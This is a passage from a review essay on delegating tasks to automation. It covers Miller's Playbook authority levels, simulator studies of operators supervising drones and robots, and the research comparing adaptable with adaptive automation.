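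The directions of all these changes are predicted from the design. Miller wrote in 2005 that the prototypes had not yet allowed rigorous evaluation with human operators. The walk-through therefore shows that the planner could complete a call at several levels of detail, but it does not show whether operators choose the right one.

### Detail and authority are separate controls

So far the operator has been able to vary only how far down the hierarchy to give instructions. Miller calls this abstraction in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, and defines a level of automation as having two other parts, aggregation and authority. Aggregation refers to the resources the machine may use, from a single sensor to a squad of drones. Authority applies to both tasks and resources.

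In Miller's example, a play called "Overfly target", a drone flies close enough to a target to take pictures of it. The operator can give commands at different levels of abstraction. The operator can command the whole play and let the planner arrange everything, or command its subtasks one at a time, beginning with "Achieve Airborne", which the planner might accomplish by launching a drone or requisitioning one already in the air. At the lowest level in the example, the operator sends the drone from waypoint to waypoint.

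The machine's authority can vary at every one of those levels. Miller proposes seven degrees of it.

| Authority | What the machine may do | What remains for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Plan and carry out the task without reporting | Nothing further |
| Inform | Plan and carry out the task, then report | Reading the report, with no power to intervene |
| Override | Plan and act while keeping the operator informed | Watching, and stepping in if necessary |
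| Approval | Plan, then wait for permission to act | Reviewing the plan and approving or rejecting it |
| Recommend | Propose courses of action | Choosing one, and choosing who carries it out |
| Monitor | Follow the operator's work and offer criticism | Planning and carrying out the task |
| None | Nothing | The whole task |

An operator can call "Overfly target" and name only the target. If the drone has full authority, it takes off on a route the operator has never seen. If it needs approval, it shows the operator the same route on the screen and waits. The instruction is the same in both cases, but with approval, an odd turn over the river doesn't surprise the operator, who has already seen it on the screen.

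Fixing decisions in advance and reviewing the machine's plan both take the operator's attention. In the bridge example, fixing the six open decisions in advance would take 30 seconds, at five seconds each. Reading the machine's choices would take 12 seconds, at two seconds each, and reveal just as much. Approval gives the operator the same information in less time only if they read the plan and find nothing wrong with it. Rejecting the plan means adding a stipulation and waiting for another plan. The request for approval also arrives when the plan is ready, which may be when the operator is busiest, and with five drones there are five requests.

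In *Trust and Delegation*, Miller writes that reviewing or negotiating a plan takes even longer than giving detailed instructions, but gives the supervisor a better understanding of what the subordinate will do. Judging by the figures above, whether it takes longer must depend on how much detail the operator would otherwise have given.

Under override authority, the drone proceeds without waiting unless the operator objects, so a plan that needs no correction isn't delayed. But the operator has to notice the bad turn in time, and Miller acknowledges that this isn't guaranteed and that a late intervention could make the system unstable. Under inform authority, the operator learns about the turn only from the report, which may help in predicting the next mission but not this one.

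An operator can also combine plenty of detail with full authority, as when a drone receives every waypoint and then flies without further contact. Authority can vary within a play. Miller suggests that a machine might need approval to get a drone airborne, have full authority to fly it to the target, only recommend how to photograph the target, and report on the departure afterwards. Authority can also depend on the resource, so that the machine uses the company's own drone freely but has to ask for the battalion's. Where standing rules require a human to approve the release of weapons, the machine would never get more than approval authority over that subtask, whatever authority it had over the rest.

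Setting authority this way lets the operator focus on the few steps where a surprise would do harm. Miller reports that early versions of Playbook kept authority largely constant. The planner could devise any plan that met the operator's constraints, then submitted it for approval before or during execution. These prototypes let operators vary the detail of their instructions, but hardly tested letting them vary the planner's authority.

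### When the play does not fit

An operator can choose how much detail to give a play only if that play is in the library. The prototype supported three types of mission. In principle, users could define others from scratch or from existing tasks, but Miller and colleagues had not built that function. An operator who wanted something else would have had to work without the planner's help or use the nearest available play. The library therefore limits the combined competency of operator and machine, however skilled either is.

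The planner must also be able to complete what the operator starts. Its plans are guaranteed to be feasible only under the constraints it contains. If nobody has entered the new radio mast on the ridge, the planner can return a route that runs through it. A short call relies on these hidden constraints more than a detailed one does, because the operator has drawn less of the route.

Detailed instructions bring the opposite problem, because they can leave the planner with no solution. In Miller's example, an operator stipulates targets that the aircraft doesn't have enough fuel to reach. The conflict may be harder to spot when several reasonable instructions combine. Suppose an aircraft can fly 600 kilometers, and the direct trip to the target and back is 500. The operator stipulates a detour around a town, which adds 70 kilometers, and a return along the coast, which adds 60. The aircraft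 could manage either one, but both together make the trip 630 kilometers. The planner reports the failure, and the operator has to decide which instruction to drop, which wouldn't have been necessary with the five-selection call. When detailed instructions fail, the operator therefore spends time undoing them as well as entering them.

Missions already in progress are also difficult to handle. If an operator tells a drone circling overhead to begin an Airfield Denial mission, the system should detect that the take-off in the template is unnecessary. Miller described this as one of the current challenges in 2005, when the group was extending Playbook from planning to live control. In *Enabling Dynamic Delegation Interactions with Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Miller, Draper and colleagues (2013) still aimed for all the flexibility a human supervisor has in instructing, redirecting and overriding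 well-trained people. A tool that accepts plans only before take-off offers much less flexibility than that.

Even a play that fits the situation and has a feasible plan leaves some things unsaid. A football captain who calls a Hail Mary does not have to tell the players not to bring guns. In *Trust and Delegation*, Miller calls such unspoken rules and priorities a "backplane", and thinks that no instruction could be short without them. Some machines have simple versions, such as a drone that is programmed to return to a set point when it loses its control signal. Miller would like the software to warn the pilot before a play begins if the play will use so much fuel that the aircraft has to turn back. But an operator may misjudge which rules are built into the machine, and Miller concedes that explicit instructions and background rules can interact to produce unexpected results in any moderately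 complex system. Choosing a different level of detail does not remove this problem, because the operator does not know which assumption to spell out.

### One level, or several within a single decision?

Miller's idea of varying authority from one subtask to the next has a recent parallel in naval research. In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) at TNO, a Dutch research organization, asked how officers should share control with a fleet of uncrewed boats. They adapted an eight-level scale from NASA that divides each decision into four steps: observing, orienting (making sense of the observations), deciding and acting.

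The researchers call level 5 "play delegation", but the operator picks the play in Playbook, whereas at level 5 the human sets goals and constraints and the machine selects a suitable play. The machine then carries it out unless the human vetoes it in time. The researchers did not test this level, but they built interfaces for levels 4 and 6. At level 4, the machine ranks possible tasks and the human selects one. At level 6, the human provides goals, and the machine devises tasks and begins the best one, after which the human can still intervene.

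Two experts in naval operations tried both interfaces in a scenario that went from low urgency to an acute threat. They didn't clearly prefer either level, and each had strengths in different situations. The researchers then designed a mixed version and showed it to two more experts. In this version, the machine filters and interprets the sensor data largely by itself and shows the details on demand. It proposes ranked actions with reasons, but the human can overrule the ranking. Routine maneuvers, such as keeping the boats out of each other's way, happen automatically, while actions that are critical to safety or could escalate a conflict wait for the human. Van Tuijn and colleagues report that the experts preferred a level that varied with the step and the context over one level throughout.

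Four experts' opinions on interfaces can show that a uniform level feels wrong in places, but not that a mixture leads to better decisions or fewer surprises. The researchers say their claims for the mixed version still need full evaluation. The result still fits Miller's argument that a single number describes delegation badly.

In this design, a critical action proceeds once the human approves it or a visible countdown runs out. This works like Miller's approval authority when the officer has time to spare, but it easily weakens to override authority when the officer is busy with another boat. The action then goes ahead unless the officer objects, at the time when the officer is least able to do so.

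The researchers themselves list mode confusion as a drawback, because an operator may misunderstand who is in control when several settings are in use. They propose displaying the mode at the moment of action and letting crews lock critical tasks before the mission, so that nobody can switch those tasks to autonomous execution once it starts.

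## Does choosing the level of detail improve results, and at what cost?

Playbook's designers reasoned that a short instruction saves the operator work and a detailed one makes the machine's behavior easier to predict. An operator who can choose between them should therefore do better than one limited to either. Researchers have tested this in simulators by comparing interfaces that offer several levels of detail with interfaces that offer only one, usually with one person supervising a handful of robots or drones. Other teams built interfaces with several levels and asked pilots or operators for their opinions, which can reveal a confusing screen but are a poor guide to performance.

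### A robot game with up to eight robots

The first experiments used RoboFlag, a computer game in which one person supervises a team of robots that tries to capture the flag of an equally large team. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three of these experiments. Depending on the interface, participants could send robots to points on the map, call plays such as patrolling the border, or do both.

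In the first experiment, the delegation interface shortened missions and made them succeed more often when participants could not know whether the opponent would attack or defend. This result is close to a measure of competency, because the team had to cope with more than one kind of opponent. In the second experiment, participants performed best when they had both plays and waypoints, but they rated their workload slightly higher.

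The third experiment compared eight interfaces. Four restricted participants, for instance to moving single robots between waypoints. The other four let participants choose how many robots to command together, and one also let them choose between waypoints, plays and broader plays for a whole group. Participants performed better with the flexible interfaces when they had four robots, but not when they had eight.

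Choosing among so many options may have taken attention that participants needed for the game. In *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface*, Furukawa (2005) tested this explanation by simulating an operator 1,000 times for each interface and team size. Estimated workload was high with the most flexible interface, especially with eight robots, which roughly matched participants' own ratings. However, Furukawa assumed that people take longer to decide when they have more options, so the simulation shows only that the explanation is plausible.

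These results cover success, time and workload, but do not show whether participants could predict their own robots' moves. Freedy and colleagues, who included Parasuraman, wrote in 2007 that the experiments had partially validated delegation interfaces on a relatively simple task. They wanted tests in realistic military scenarios, and named unbalanced workload and long task-switching times as possible drawbacks.

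### The time it takes to change an instruction

A switching cost is the extra time people need to start a different task instead of repeating the last one. Peter Squire, another member of the RoboFlag team, reported with Trafton and Parasuraman in 2006 that participants in the same kind of game took longer to give instructions when they changed strategy. The extra time was smaller with a flexible delegation interface than with one that offered only fixed automated behaviors.

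In a later experiment, published in 2010, Squire and Parasuraman varied the number of robots and the level of automation. Participants again lost time when they switched between kinds of action, and they lost more at a high level of automation than at a low one. Perhaps someone who has commanded a whole team with one play must work out what each robot is doing before they can change anything. Switching was no slower with eight robots than with four.

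This last result makes it harder to explain why the flexible interfaces lost their advantage in the third RoboFlag experiment. If a switch takes the same time with eight robots as with four, slower switching can't be the reason. Participants may have switched more often, since eight robots gave them more occasions to, or the cause may have been something else, such as the time needed to look at twice as many robots.

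The extra time needed to switch between types of instruction counts as workload here because it is spent instructing the automation. Choosing the level of detail from moment to moment can add to this workload, since each change of level is a switch. Suppose an instruction takes four seconds if it is the same type as the last one and six seconds if it is a different type. An operator who gives 30 instructions and changes type every time spends almost a minute longer than one who never changes. The changes are worthwhile only if the better-chosen instructions save at least that much time on surprises and corrections.

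*Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) cites a 2017 analysis by Hocraffer and Nam of 27 papers on interfaces for drone swarms, which advised against frequent task switching because it harms situation awareness. The paper's own design lets a fighter pilot choose how much detail to see about a plan for several drones. The screen always shows the plan's expected success, its risks and a few factors behind them, and the pilot can open a panel for more. A pilot who is busy flying can therefore ignore most of the plan, but opening the panel takes attention away from something else. Ernst and colleagues had not yet evaluated the display with fighter pilots.

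### Plays and manual control with shared drones

*Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (Fern, Draper and colleagues, 2018) compared plays with manual control in a busier setting than RoboFlag. Twelve men aged 19 to 25 worked in six pairs, and each pair shared three or five simulated drones. The men all played video games for at least ten hours a week, but none had military experience or had flown an aircraft or drone.

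In each eight-minute mission, one partner watched a building entrance in a city while the other watched a suburban road. They had to mark civilian vehicles, track military ones and answer chat messages. If a gun appeared on a military vehicle, the vehicle became a high-value target, and the participant had to confirm it with a second drone's camera before firing. Partners could ask each other for drones, and the one controlling the drone had to approve the transfer.

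Every participant used three kinds of control. In the manual condition, they set each drone's waypoints and aimed each camera themselves. In another condition, they also had sensor tools, which showed where each camera was pointed, kept a camera on the same patch of ground, and linked cameras so they moved together.

In the third condition, participants had three plays. The first sent drones to watch chosen places, the second made them follow a road, and the third locked cameras on a target and put the laser and missile on standby. The participant still had to fire. Participants could choose the drones for a play or let the software choose from those under their control.

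| Average result | Manual control | Sensor tools | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-value targets fired on correctly | 56% | 32% | 60% |
| Time to fire on one in the city | 65 seconds | 32 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Civilian vehicles marked correctly | 58% | 60% | 66% |
| Chat messages answered | 64% | 54% | 55% |
| Time to answer a message | 28 seconds | 32 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Composite score | 62% | 48% | 66% |

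Plays clearly helped with some tasks. Participants marked more civilian vehicles correctly than with either alternative, and in the city they fired on high-value targets in about half the time they needed under manual control. The three conditions did not differ in firing time on the road or in how accurately participants tracked military vehicles, which averaged 59 percent. Participants answered more chat messages under manual control, but the difference was little more than half a message out of six per mission.

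The composite score weighted tasks by priority, with 50 points for a high-value target and 5 for a civilian vehicle. Fern and colleagues describe performance with plays as better overall, but the 4.6-point difference between plays and manual control was not statistically significant. It was also small in practical terms, amounting to 20 to 26 points depending on the mission, while tracking one more military vehicle instead of missing it was worth 30. With so few participants, whose scores also depended on their partners, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

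Workload did not differ significantly either, with average NASA-TLX ratings near the middle of the scale in every condition. This is disappointing for an interface meant to save effort, but participants may have used the saved effort to mark more vehicles. With plays, they answered fewer chat messages but answered them faster, so the chat task gives conflicting evidence about workload even if it is treated as a measure of spare attention.

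Having five drones instead of three also raised pairs' composite scores by 6.5 points, without significantly increasing the workload they reported. The experiment did not test whether participants found five drones harder to predict.

The participants' opinions were a poor guide to these results. They found the sensor tools easy to use and rated their usefulness at 6.75 out of 7, the same as the plays. But their composite score with the tools was the lowest of the three conditions, and significantly lower than with no tools at all. With questionnaires alone, the researchers would have concluded that the tools and the plays were about equally good.

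### When no play fits

The plays in that experiment closely matched its missions, with one for watching a place, one for watching a road and one for preparing to fire. In real operations, something will eventually happen that no play covers. The operator then has to notice that the current play is wrong, stop it and take over by hand. Operators who rely on plays might be slower to do this, because they expect the automation to handle the situation or have had less practice with manual control.

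Shaw and colleagues tested this in 2010 in the same army-developed simulator. Participants supervised three drones in easier and harder missions, with up to three levels of delegation. Each mission included an unexpected event that the higher levels could not handle well, so participants had to use manual control. They reacted fastest, and performed better in both kinds of mission, when they had the highest level of delegation and could also return to manual control.

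This supports the argument for offering several levels. A drone system with only high-level plays would have had no good response to the unexpected event, so manual control widened the range of situations that the operator and the drones could handle together. Manual control also required the most work from the operator, so the gain in competency increased workload, as Miller and Parasuraman's argument predicts, but only during the event that made manual control necessary.

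Fern and colleagues cite this experiment, Fern and Shively (2009), and Miller, Shaw and colleagues (2011) as evidence that plays improve mission performance and reduce workload. Those studies compared plays with manual control or with automation that handles one drone at a time. Fern and colleagues' own later experiment found no workload benefit, so the reduction probably depends on the mission and how much of it the plays cover.

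Miller's group also classified situations with no suitable play or only a poorly fitting one, and explored some of them in three experiments. Such experiments are limited because an event is a complete surprise only the first time, so each participant can supply very little data on it. Bainbridge also warned that manual skills fade over weeks or months without use, but participants in a simulator have usually practiced them the same day. A fast response in the laboratory is good evidence that having plays available doesn't immediately make people complacent, but little evidence of how an operator would respond after calling plays every day for a year.

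### From stick and throttle to a dozen vehicles

The US Air Force Research Laboratory developed interfaces with a wider range of levels. Calhoun, Draper and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptable Automation Interface for Multi-Unmanned Aerial Systems Control*, built a laptop simulation with four control modes. These ranged from flying a drone with stick and throttle to giving a single command that started a "play", a series of automated tasks. Pilots could switch modes during a mission, for example by taking manual control of a drone and later returning it to a play.

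Pilots and video gamers tried the system in 90-minute sessions, thinking aloud as they worked, and then filled in questionnaires. Calhoun and colleagues concluded that the interface was promising. Comments made during a task can show exactly where people become confused, which suits a preliminary evaluation. But talking takes time and attention, which makes it harder to measure workload in the same session. The study also did not set out to show that people perform better with four modes than with one.

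The laboratory's later work includes IMPACT, the control station that warns the operator if a vehicle will arrive late. Its operator defends a simulated military base with vehicles on land, at sea and in the air. To watch a building from above, the operator can call an air surveillance play and name the building. The software then recommends a drone, taking account of travel time and fuel, and plans a route around no-fly zones. The operator can add information to the call that the software lacks, such as poor visibility near the building, or choose the vehicle personally. At the most detailed level, the operator can steer the vehicle by hand.

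Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017) report in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* that evaluations indicated one operator could effectively manage a dozen simulated vehicles. In RoboFlag, the advantage of flexible control disappeared with eight robots. The two results are compatible because a patrol boat can be left alone for minutes at a time, while a robot in a contested game may need a new order within seconds. IMPACT's software also did more of the planning. Draper and colleagues describe what one operator could manage with the complete system, so their result is best read as a successful demonstration, and it doesn't show how much of the success came from being able to vary the level of detail.

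In an early trial of IMPACT, operators could call plays by mouse, touch or speech. They overwhelmingly chose the mouse, partly because the touchscreen was imprecise and the speech recognition made many mistakes. The trial compared ways of entering an instruction, which affect workload, but it did not compare short instructions with detailed ones.

Calling plays also adds work, because the operator has to remember what each play is for. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* describes a screen that lists an IMPACT operator's tasks by priority and shows who is responsible for each. Twenty-four people used it, half with a human teammate and half with an autonomous one. They gave it average ratings above 4 out of 5 for its appearance, icons, task order and the clarity of the next step.

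Despite these ratings, they wanted a more visible link between tasks and plays, and complained that they had to open a separate window to see a task's progress. In response, the designers gave each task its own color, used that color for its plays, and showed progress on the main screen. They expected operators to complete missions more effectively with the new version, but left the comparison for a later study.

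### Single pilots and ground dispatchers

Airlines normally have two pilots in the cockpit. Researchers have studied whether one pilot could fly with support from an automated teammate and ground staff, with the second pilot's work shared among them. In 2021 Tokadlı, Dorneich and Matessa published an evaluation of a Playbook interface for this arrangement. Twenty pilots used it in a flight simulator to call plays and modify them together with the automated teammate.

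The pilots preferred the Playbook interface for working with the teammate, but they wanted it to communicate more like a person. *Comparison and synthesis of two aerospace case studies* (Tokadlı and Dorneich, 2023) reports that the pilots felt they had become supervisors and were willing to give the automated copilot as many tasks as possible. They used the Playbook interface to see what the copilot was doing and why. Because they could hand over most tasks, they did not think their workload would be much higher than with a human copilot.

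This evidence is encouraging, and it comes from people who know the job, unlike the video gamers who controlled drones in Fern and colleagues' experiment. But the pilots' judgment that workload would not rise much is an expectation, based on comparing flying with the automated copilot to their experience of flying with a human one, rather than a measurement during a difficult flight. Tokadlı and Dorneich also cite research suggesting that single-pilot flying may increase workload when the automation misunderstands what the pilot intends.

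The pilots relied on the interface to understand the copilot's reasoning, which also suggests that they could not easily predict its actions without help. Some pilots changed their minds about automated copilots after the experiment, yet still preferred to work with a human. They wanted a copilot that took a fuller part in decisions, beyond carrying out called plays. Such a copilot might make the pair more competent because it could object to a bad plan, but the pilot would also have to predict its judgments. In interviews for the same project, experienced pilots noted that captains today can assume a certain standard of judgment from a colleague's training, but would at first struggle to assess a machine's judgment.

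NASA's research on smaller crews also covered ground staff. *Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming to an Advanced Ground Station* (Ho, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) describes R-HATS, software for a dispatcher who supports many aircraft, including some with only one pilot on the flight deck. When a complicated event occurs, such as an airport closure, the dispatcher can call a play. R-HATS then identifies the tasks the event requires, such as finding alternative airports and sending new routes to the aircraft, and can carry them out itself when this is safe and appropriate.

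An airport closure shows why a short call is attractive. Suppose 20 aircraft are heading for the airport, and the dispatcher needs two minutes per aircraft to find and send a new route. The last crew would wait 40 minutes. With a single play, the software can start on all 20 at once. Checking each new route for 15 seconds would then take the dispatcher five minutes. A dispatcher who skips the checks saves that time but may not know where an aircraft is going until its crew asks.

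The dispatcher also has to know which steps R-HATS will take on its own, because "safe and appropriate" leaves room for judgment. If R-HATS sends a route during one closure but waits for approval during the next, the dispatcher may wrongly assume that an aircraft has its instructions.

Ho and colleagues built R-HATS because they expected this kind of teamwork to reduce workload and improve situation awareness and performance. The design shows that a play can cover an event affecting many aircraft at once, but its effects on dispatchers' workload and their ability to foresee new routes still needed to be tested experimentally. The team planned further development and testing.

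### What a direct test would require

None of these studies moved operators systematically through several levels of detail while measuring competency, workload and unpredictability together. The third RoboFlag experiment came closest on workload, because it compared three levels of command and recorded both performance and workload ratings. Shaw and colleagues came closer on competency, because they included a situation that some levels could not handle. Calhoun and colleagues offered four control modes but collected opinions about them.

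The largest gap in the evidence concerns unpredictability. *Best of Both Worlds Design and Evaluation of an Adaptive Delegation Interface* (de Visser, Kidwell and colleagues, 2013) studied the related question of whether people understood the language its interface used to represent a team of humans and vehicles. An operator who misreads a plan will probably be surprised by what follows, but one who reads it correctly may still be unable to say what a drone will do when the wind changes. A direct test of unpredictability would have to ask operators what the drone will do in such cases.

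Such a study would also have to assign the level of detail in at least some missions, because letting operators choose can produce misleading results. Suppose detailed calls work better in both easy and hard missions, succeeding in 95 percent of easy ones and 60 percent of hard ones, compared with 90 percent and 40 percent for short calls. Suppose also that sensible operators fly 100 missions of each kind, using short calls for 80 of the easy missions, detailed calls for 80 of the hard ones, and the other type for the rest. Short calls would then succeed 80 percent of the time overall, and detailed calls only 67 percent. A researcher who looked only at these totals would conclude that giving more detail lowers the success rate.

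In one workable design, each participant would fly missions at three assigned levels of detail in four kinds of situation, including at least one that no play fits. The researchers could run each combination twice, once pausing the mission to ask the participant what the machine will do next, and once without interruption to time the instructing, checking and correcting. With eight-minute missions like those of Fern and colleagues, the 24 runs would take a little over three hours, which is feasible over two sessions.

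The missions with an assigned level of detail would show whether adding detail makes the machine easier to predict, and how much extra work this takes. Letting the same participants choose the level in further missions would test the practical value of Playbook. If they did no better than with the best single level, either they had chosen badly or choosing had taken up the time it was supposed to save. The timings could help distinguish these explanations, especially if the researchers repeated the test with more vehicles, because the advantage of flexible control in RoboFlag disappeared when there were more vehicles.

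## Should the operator or the machine decide how much is automated?

Playbook is adaptable automation, in which the operator changes the level of automation, whereas in adaptive automation the machine does. Each change is a decision, so Miller and Parasuraman's reasoning about delegated decisions also applies to it.

### Two predictions

Suppose an operator supervising four drones normally approves every new route, but the software can take over approvals when the operator is busy. Someone or something has to notice that the operator is busy, judge that approvals are the right job to hand over, make the switch, and later reverse it.

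As with the car navigation device, adaptable automation gives the operator the work of deciding how much to automate. Adaptive automation removes that work, but the operator can't be sure whether a new route is waiting for approval or a drone is already flying it. The framework therefore predicts that adaptable automation increases the operator's workload, while adaptive automation makes the system less predictable.

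Both predictions concern the effort of managing the automation. The operator's total workload may fall whether the operator or the machine makes the switch, because the machine takes over some of the work.

One argument for adaptive automation is that operators have the least time to ask for help when they need it most. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo expected soldiers' workload to change rapidly and unpredictably, and in the extreme case soldiers would control vehicles while on the move and under fire. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* that adaptable automation gives pilots an additional task, which can be intrusive when they are already overtaxed.

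How much this matters depends on how long the busy period lasts. Suppose handing over the approvals takes six seconds and then saves 20 seconds of work per minute. The operator gets the six seconds back after 18 seconds, so the change is worthwhile in a busy period of ten minutes but not in one of 15 seconds. If the change takes a minute of searching through menus, the busy period has to last at least three minutes. The argument for adaptive automation is therefore strongest when busy periods are short, the controls are slow, or looking away for six seconds is dangerous. It is also strong when operators don't realize they are overloaded, because they won't ask for help.

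### A test with software menus

In *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* (2004), Findlater and McGrenere compared both approaches with a fixed menu. The 27 undergraduates in the study picked items from menus modeled on those in Microsoft Word. Each menu had a section at the top with room for four items, which could be reached quickly there.

In the static version, the top section always held the four items the task required most often. In the adaptive version, the software kept changing the top section to show items the participant had used frequently or recently. In the adaptable version, the section began empty, and participants could fill it themselves by clicking arrows.

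With each version, participants made the same 200 selections twice. They could customize the adaptable menus only in the break between rounds. Findlater and McGrenere compared speeds in the second round, so their comparison leaves out the time spent customizing, and including that time changes the result.

| Average time in seconds | Static | Adaptable | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 200 selections | 327 | 411 | 354 |
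| Customizing | 0 | 142 | 0 |
| Second 200 selections | 307 | 319 | 332 |
| Total | 634 | 872 | 686 |

Over the whole session, users took about three minutes longer with the adaptable menus than with the adaptive ones. This is the predicted extra workload, although the empty top section made it larger than it had to be. In the second round, users were about 13 seconds faster on average with the adaptable menus. At that rate, a user would need roughly 2,200 more selections to recover the 142 seconds. The office assistant whose records supplied the task made 200 such selections in about four weeks, so 2,200 would have taken her most of a year.

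The average combines very different results from people who customized properly and people who did not. Three participants didn't customize at all, and two others filled in only one of the three menus. The remaining 22 took 301 seconds for the second round with their own menus and 327 seconds with the adaptive ones. They were as fast with their own menus as with the static ones, whose designers had known in advance which items would be needed.

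Four of the five participants who failed to customize had started with the adaptable menus. Those who had used another version first had already seen how useful a well-chosen top section was. Participants who started with the adaptable menus were no faster with them than with the adaptive ones. Users of adaptable automation therefore spend effort learning that a change is worth making, as well as making it.

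The adaptive menus were slower than the static ones whatever order participants used them in, which fits the prediction that unrequested changes make a system harder to anticipate. Six people complained that the adaptive menus were inconsistent, and 15 of the 27 found them the most frustrating version, while one said this of the adaptable menus. But the experiment measured speed, errors and opinions, not whether participants could predict where an item would be. The adaptive menus may also have been slow just because their top section sometimes held the wrong items.

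A menu is a mild case of automation. It takes no action of its own, and a misplaced item delays the user by a fraction of a second. The menu also leaves the user's competency unchanged, because every item is available in all three versions.

### Control under stress and with several drones

Sauer, Kao and Wastell studied the same choice in 2012 on a simulated process plant. They trained 36 people for three hours and then tested them for four hours, partly in quiet and partly under noise. One group set the level of automation themselves. For the second, the level changed when particular events occurred in the plant, and for the third, it changed according to how well the participant performed.

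None of the three arrangements clearly led to better performance. People who set the level of automation themselves managed the system more actively and felt more confident. The group whose own performance triggered changes in the level reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than either of the other groups.

This last result contradicts the workload prediction, which was that people who managed the automation themselves would report more work than people who had it managed for them. Instead, they reported less work than the performance-based adaptive group and no more than the event-based one. Perhaps managing the level took too little effort to show up in a rating of the whole job. That might explain the tie with the event-based group, but not why the performance-based group found the work harder.

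Unpredictable changes may have given this group more monitoring to do. A change triggered by an operator's performance score is harder to foresee than one triggered by an event in the plant, because operators can't easily see their running score. *Teaming With Technology*, a 2025 meta-analysis by Jessica Johnson, suggests another explanation, that operators may worry about "being taken over" when they falter. Both explanations fit the result, but only the first supports the framework. Telling operators their score would help distinguish between the two, because the changes would be easier to foresee but would still be a judgment on the operator.

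Kidwell, Calhoun, Ruff and Parasuraman compared the two approaches in a 2012 study in which an operator supervised several simulated drones. Ruff and Calhoun summarize the results in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (2013). In some trials, participants could change the level of automation for an image analysis task at any time. In others, the software changed the level based on their performance.

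Participants took slightly longer over the images when they controlled the automation level themselves. Ruff and Calhoun attribute this to the work of managing the level, as the framework predicts. But the same participants were also slightly better at a separate task, noticing changes on the display. They should have noticed less if managing the level had used up their spare attention. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that delegating may keep operators involved and alert to the unexpected. On this view, some of the extra workload improves awareness of the situation, a benefit that the original argument doesn't include.

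### When the machine's choice adds work

An operator has to adjust whenever a task switches between manual and automatic control, even if the machine made the decision. Rowan (2023), in *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, studied this in three experiments, each with 40 participants doing several tasks at once. Their workload remained raised for a while after a switch.

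The prediction that adaptive automation saves the operator the work of switching is therefore only partly right. The automation saves the work of deciding on and entering a change, but not the work of getting used to it. A system that reacts to every brief rise in workload could increase the workload it is meant to reduce. Suppose the operator needs 10 seconds to adjust to each change, and automating a task saves 20 seconds of work per minute. If the system takes over the task for one minute and then returns it, the operator spends 20 seconds adjusting to the two changes, which cancels the saving.

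The machine also has to change the level of automation at the right times. The US Air Force laboratory group found early on that people analyzed images better when the level followed their performance than when it stayed fixed. But the group's first rule for changing the level raised it more often than it lowered it. This tended to leave participants at high levels, where complacency is more likely, so the researchers changed the rule to lower the level more readily.

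Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) then tested whether the benefit came from tying the level of automation to performance. In *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, they gave one group of participants a level that followed their performance and another group a level that changed with elapsed time. The two groups, 24 people in all, didn't differ significantly in performance. Occasional changes in level may help people stay attentive, regardless of what triggers the changes.

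The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a real advantage, and the performance-based group also experienced more changes in automation level. Ruff and colleagues recommended a follow-up in which each participant in one group would receive the same changes as a partner in the other. Operators can learn a timetable in advance, so if it worked as well as a performance trigger, a designer could get the benefits of changing levels with much less unpredictability.

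Sensors can directly measure changes in an operator's condition, but *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* points out that detecting a change doesn't establish what it means or whether automation should intervene. A racing heart may mean that a pilot is overwhelmed, or that they are concentrating hard on something they are handling well. In the second case, taking a task away interrupts them for no reason.

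### The case for leaving the choice to the operator

Gloria Calhoun, who had worked on the drone experiments, argued in the 2022 article *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation* that the operator should set the level. The experiments give reasons to agree. Operators who set the level noticed more, felt more confident and, in the stress experiment, reported less workload than people whose level followed their performance. They also don't depend on software to guess correctly when they need help.

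Operators also differ in what they want from automation. In the comparison that Ruff and Calhoun summarize, highly extraverted participants chose the highest level of automation, at which the software acted unless they vetoed its recommendation. Less extraverted participants chose a medium level, at which it waited for their consent. An adaptive system that used the same rule for everyone would suit only some operators. However, people don't necessarily perform best at the level they prefer.

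People who can change the level of automation seldom do, which is a difficulty for the adaptable approach. *How operators make use of wide-choice adaptable automation* (2017) combines five experiments with 154 participants, who could choose from as many as six levels. About 95 percent had a clear favorite, which they used more than half the time. Participants mostly favored the middle of the scale, rarely switched, and usually moved only a small distance when they did.

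This pattern weakens the workload prediction, since operators who rarely change the level spend little time changing it. It also weakens the case for adaptable automation, because someone who picks a level in the first ten minutes and keeps it has, in effect, a static system that they configured themselves. That may still be better than a level fixed by the manufacturer, but it isn't the moment-by-moment choice that Miller and Parasuraman had in mind. The number of switches doesn't show whether these operators were right to keep the same level, since that depends on how often another level would have served them better.

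Differences between levels of automation can also cause problems when the machine never changes the levels on its own. In another experiment on the same drone simulator, participants first assigned tasks to drones and then rerouted them. They performed better when both jobs had similar levels of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. Ruff and Calhoun take this as evidence of mode errors, in which a person acts on a false belief about what the automation is set to do. An operator who carefully sets the level for each job might make the same errors.

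### What the 2025 meta-analysis adds

Johnson's meta-analysis of 35 studies published between 2000 and 2025 reports effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two conditions in standard deviations. Systems with variable levels of automation reduced workload by 0.50 (95 percent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.75). If ratings follow a bell curve, the average person with variable automation reported less workload than about 69 percent of people without it. Task performance improved by 0.35 and safety, which includes situation awareness, by 0.30. Trust rose by about 0.40, though that estimate is less certain.

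These figures can't show who should set the level of automation, because Johnson counted a system as adaptive whether the machine or the user initiated the changes, and compared both kinds with fixed automation or manual control. The workload figure could come mainly from machine-initiated changes, mainly from user-initiated ones, or equally from both.

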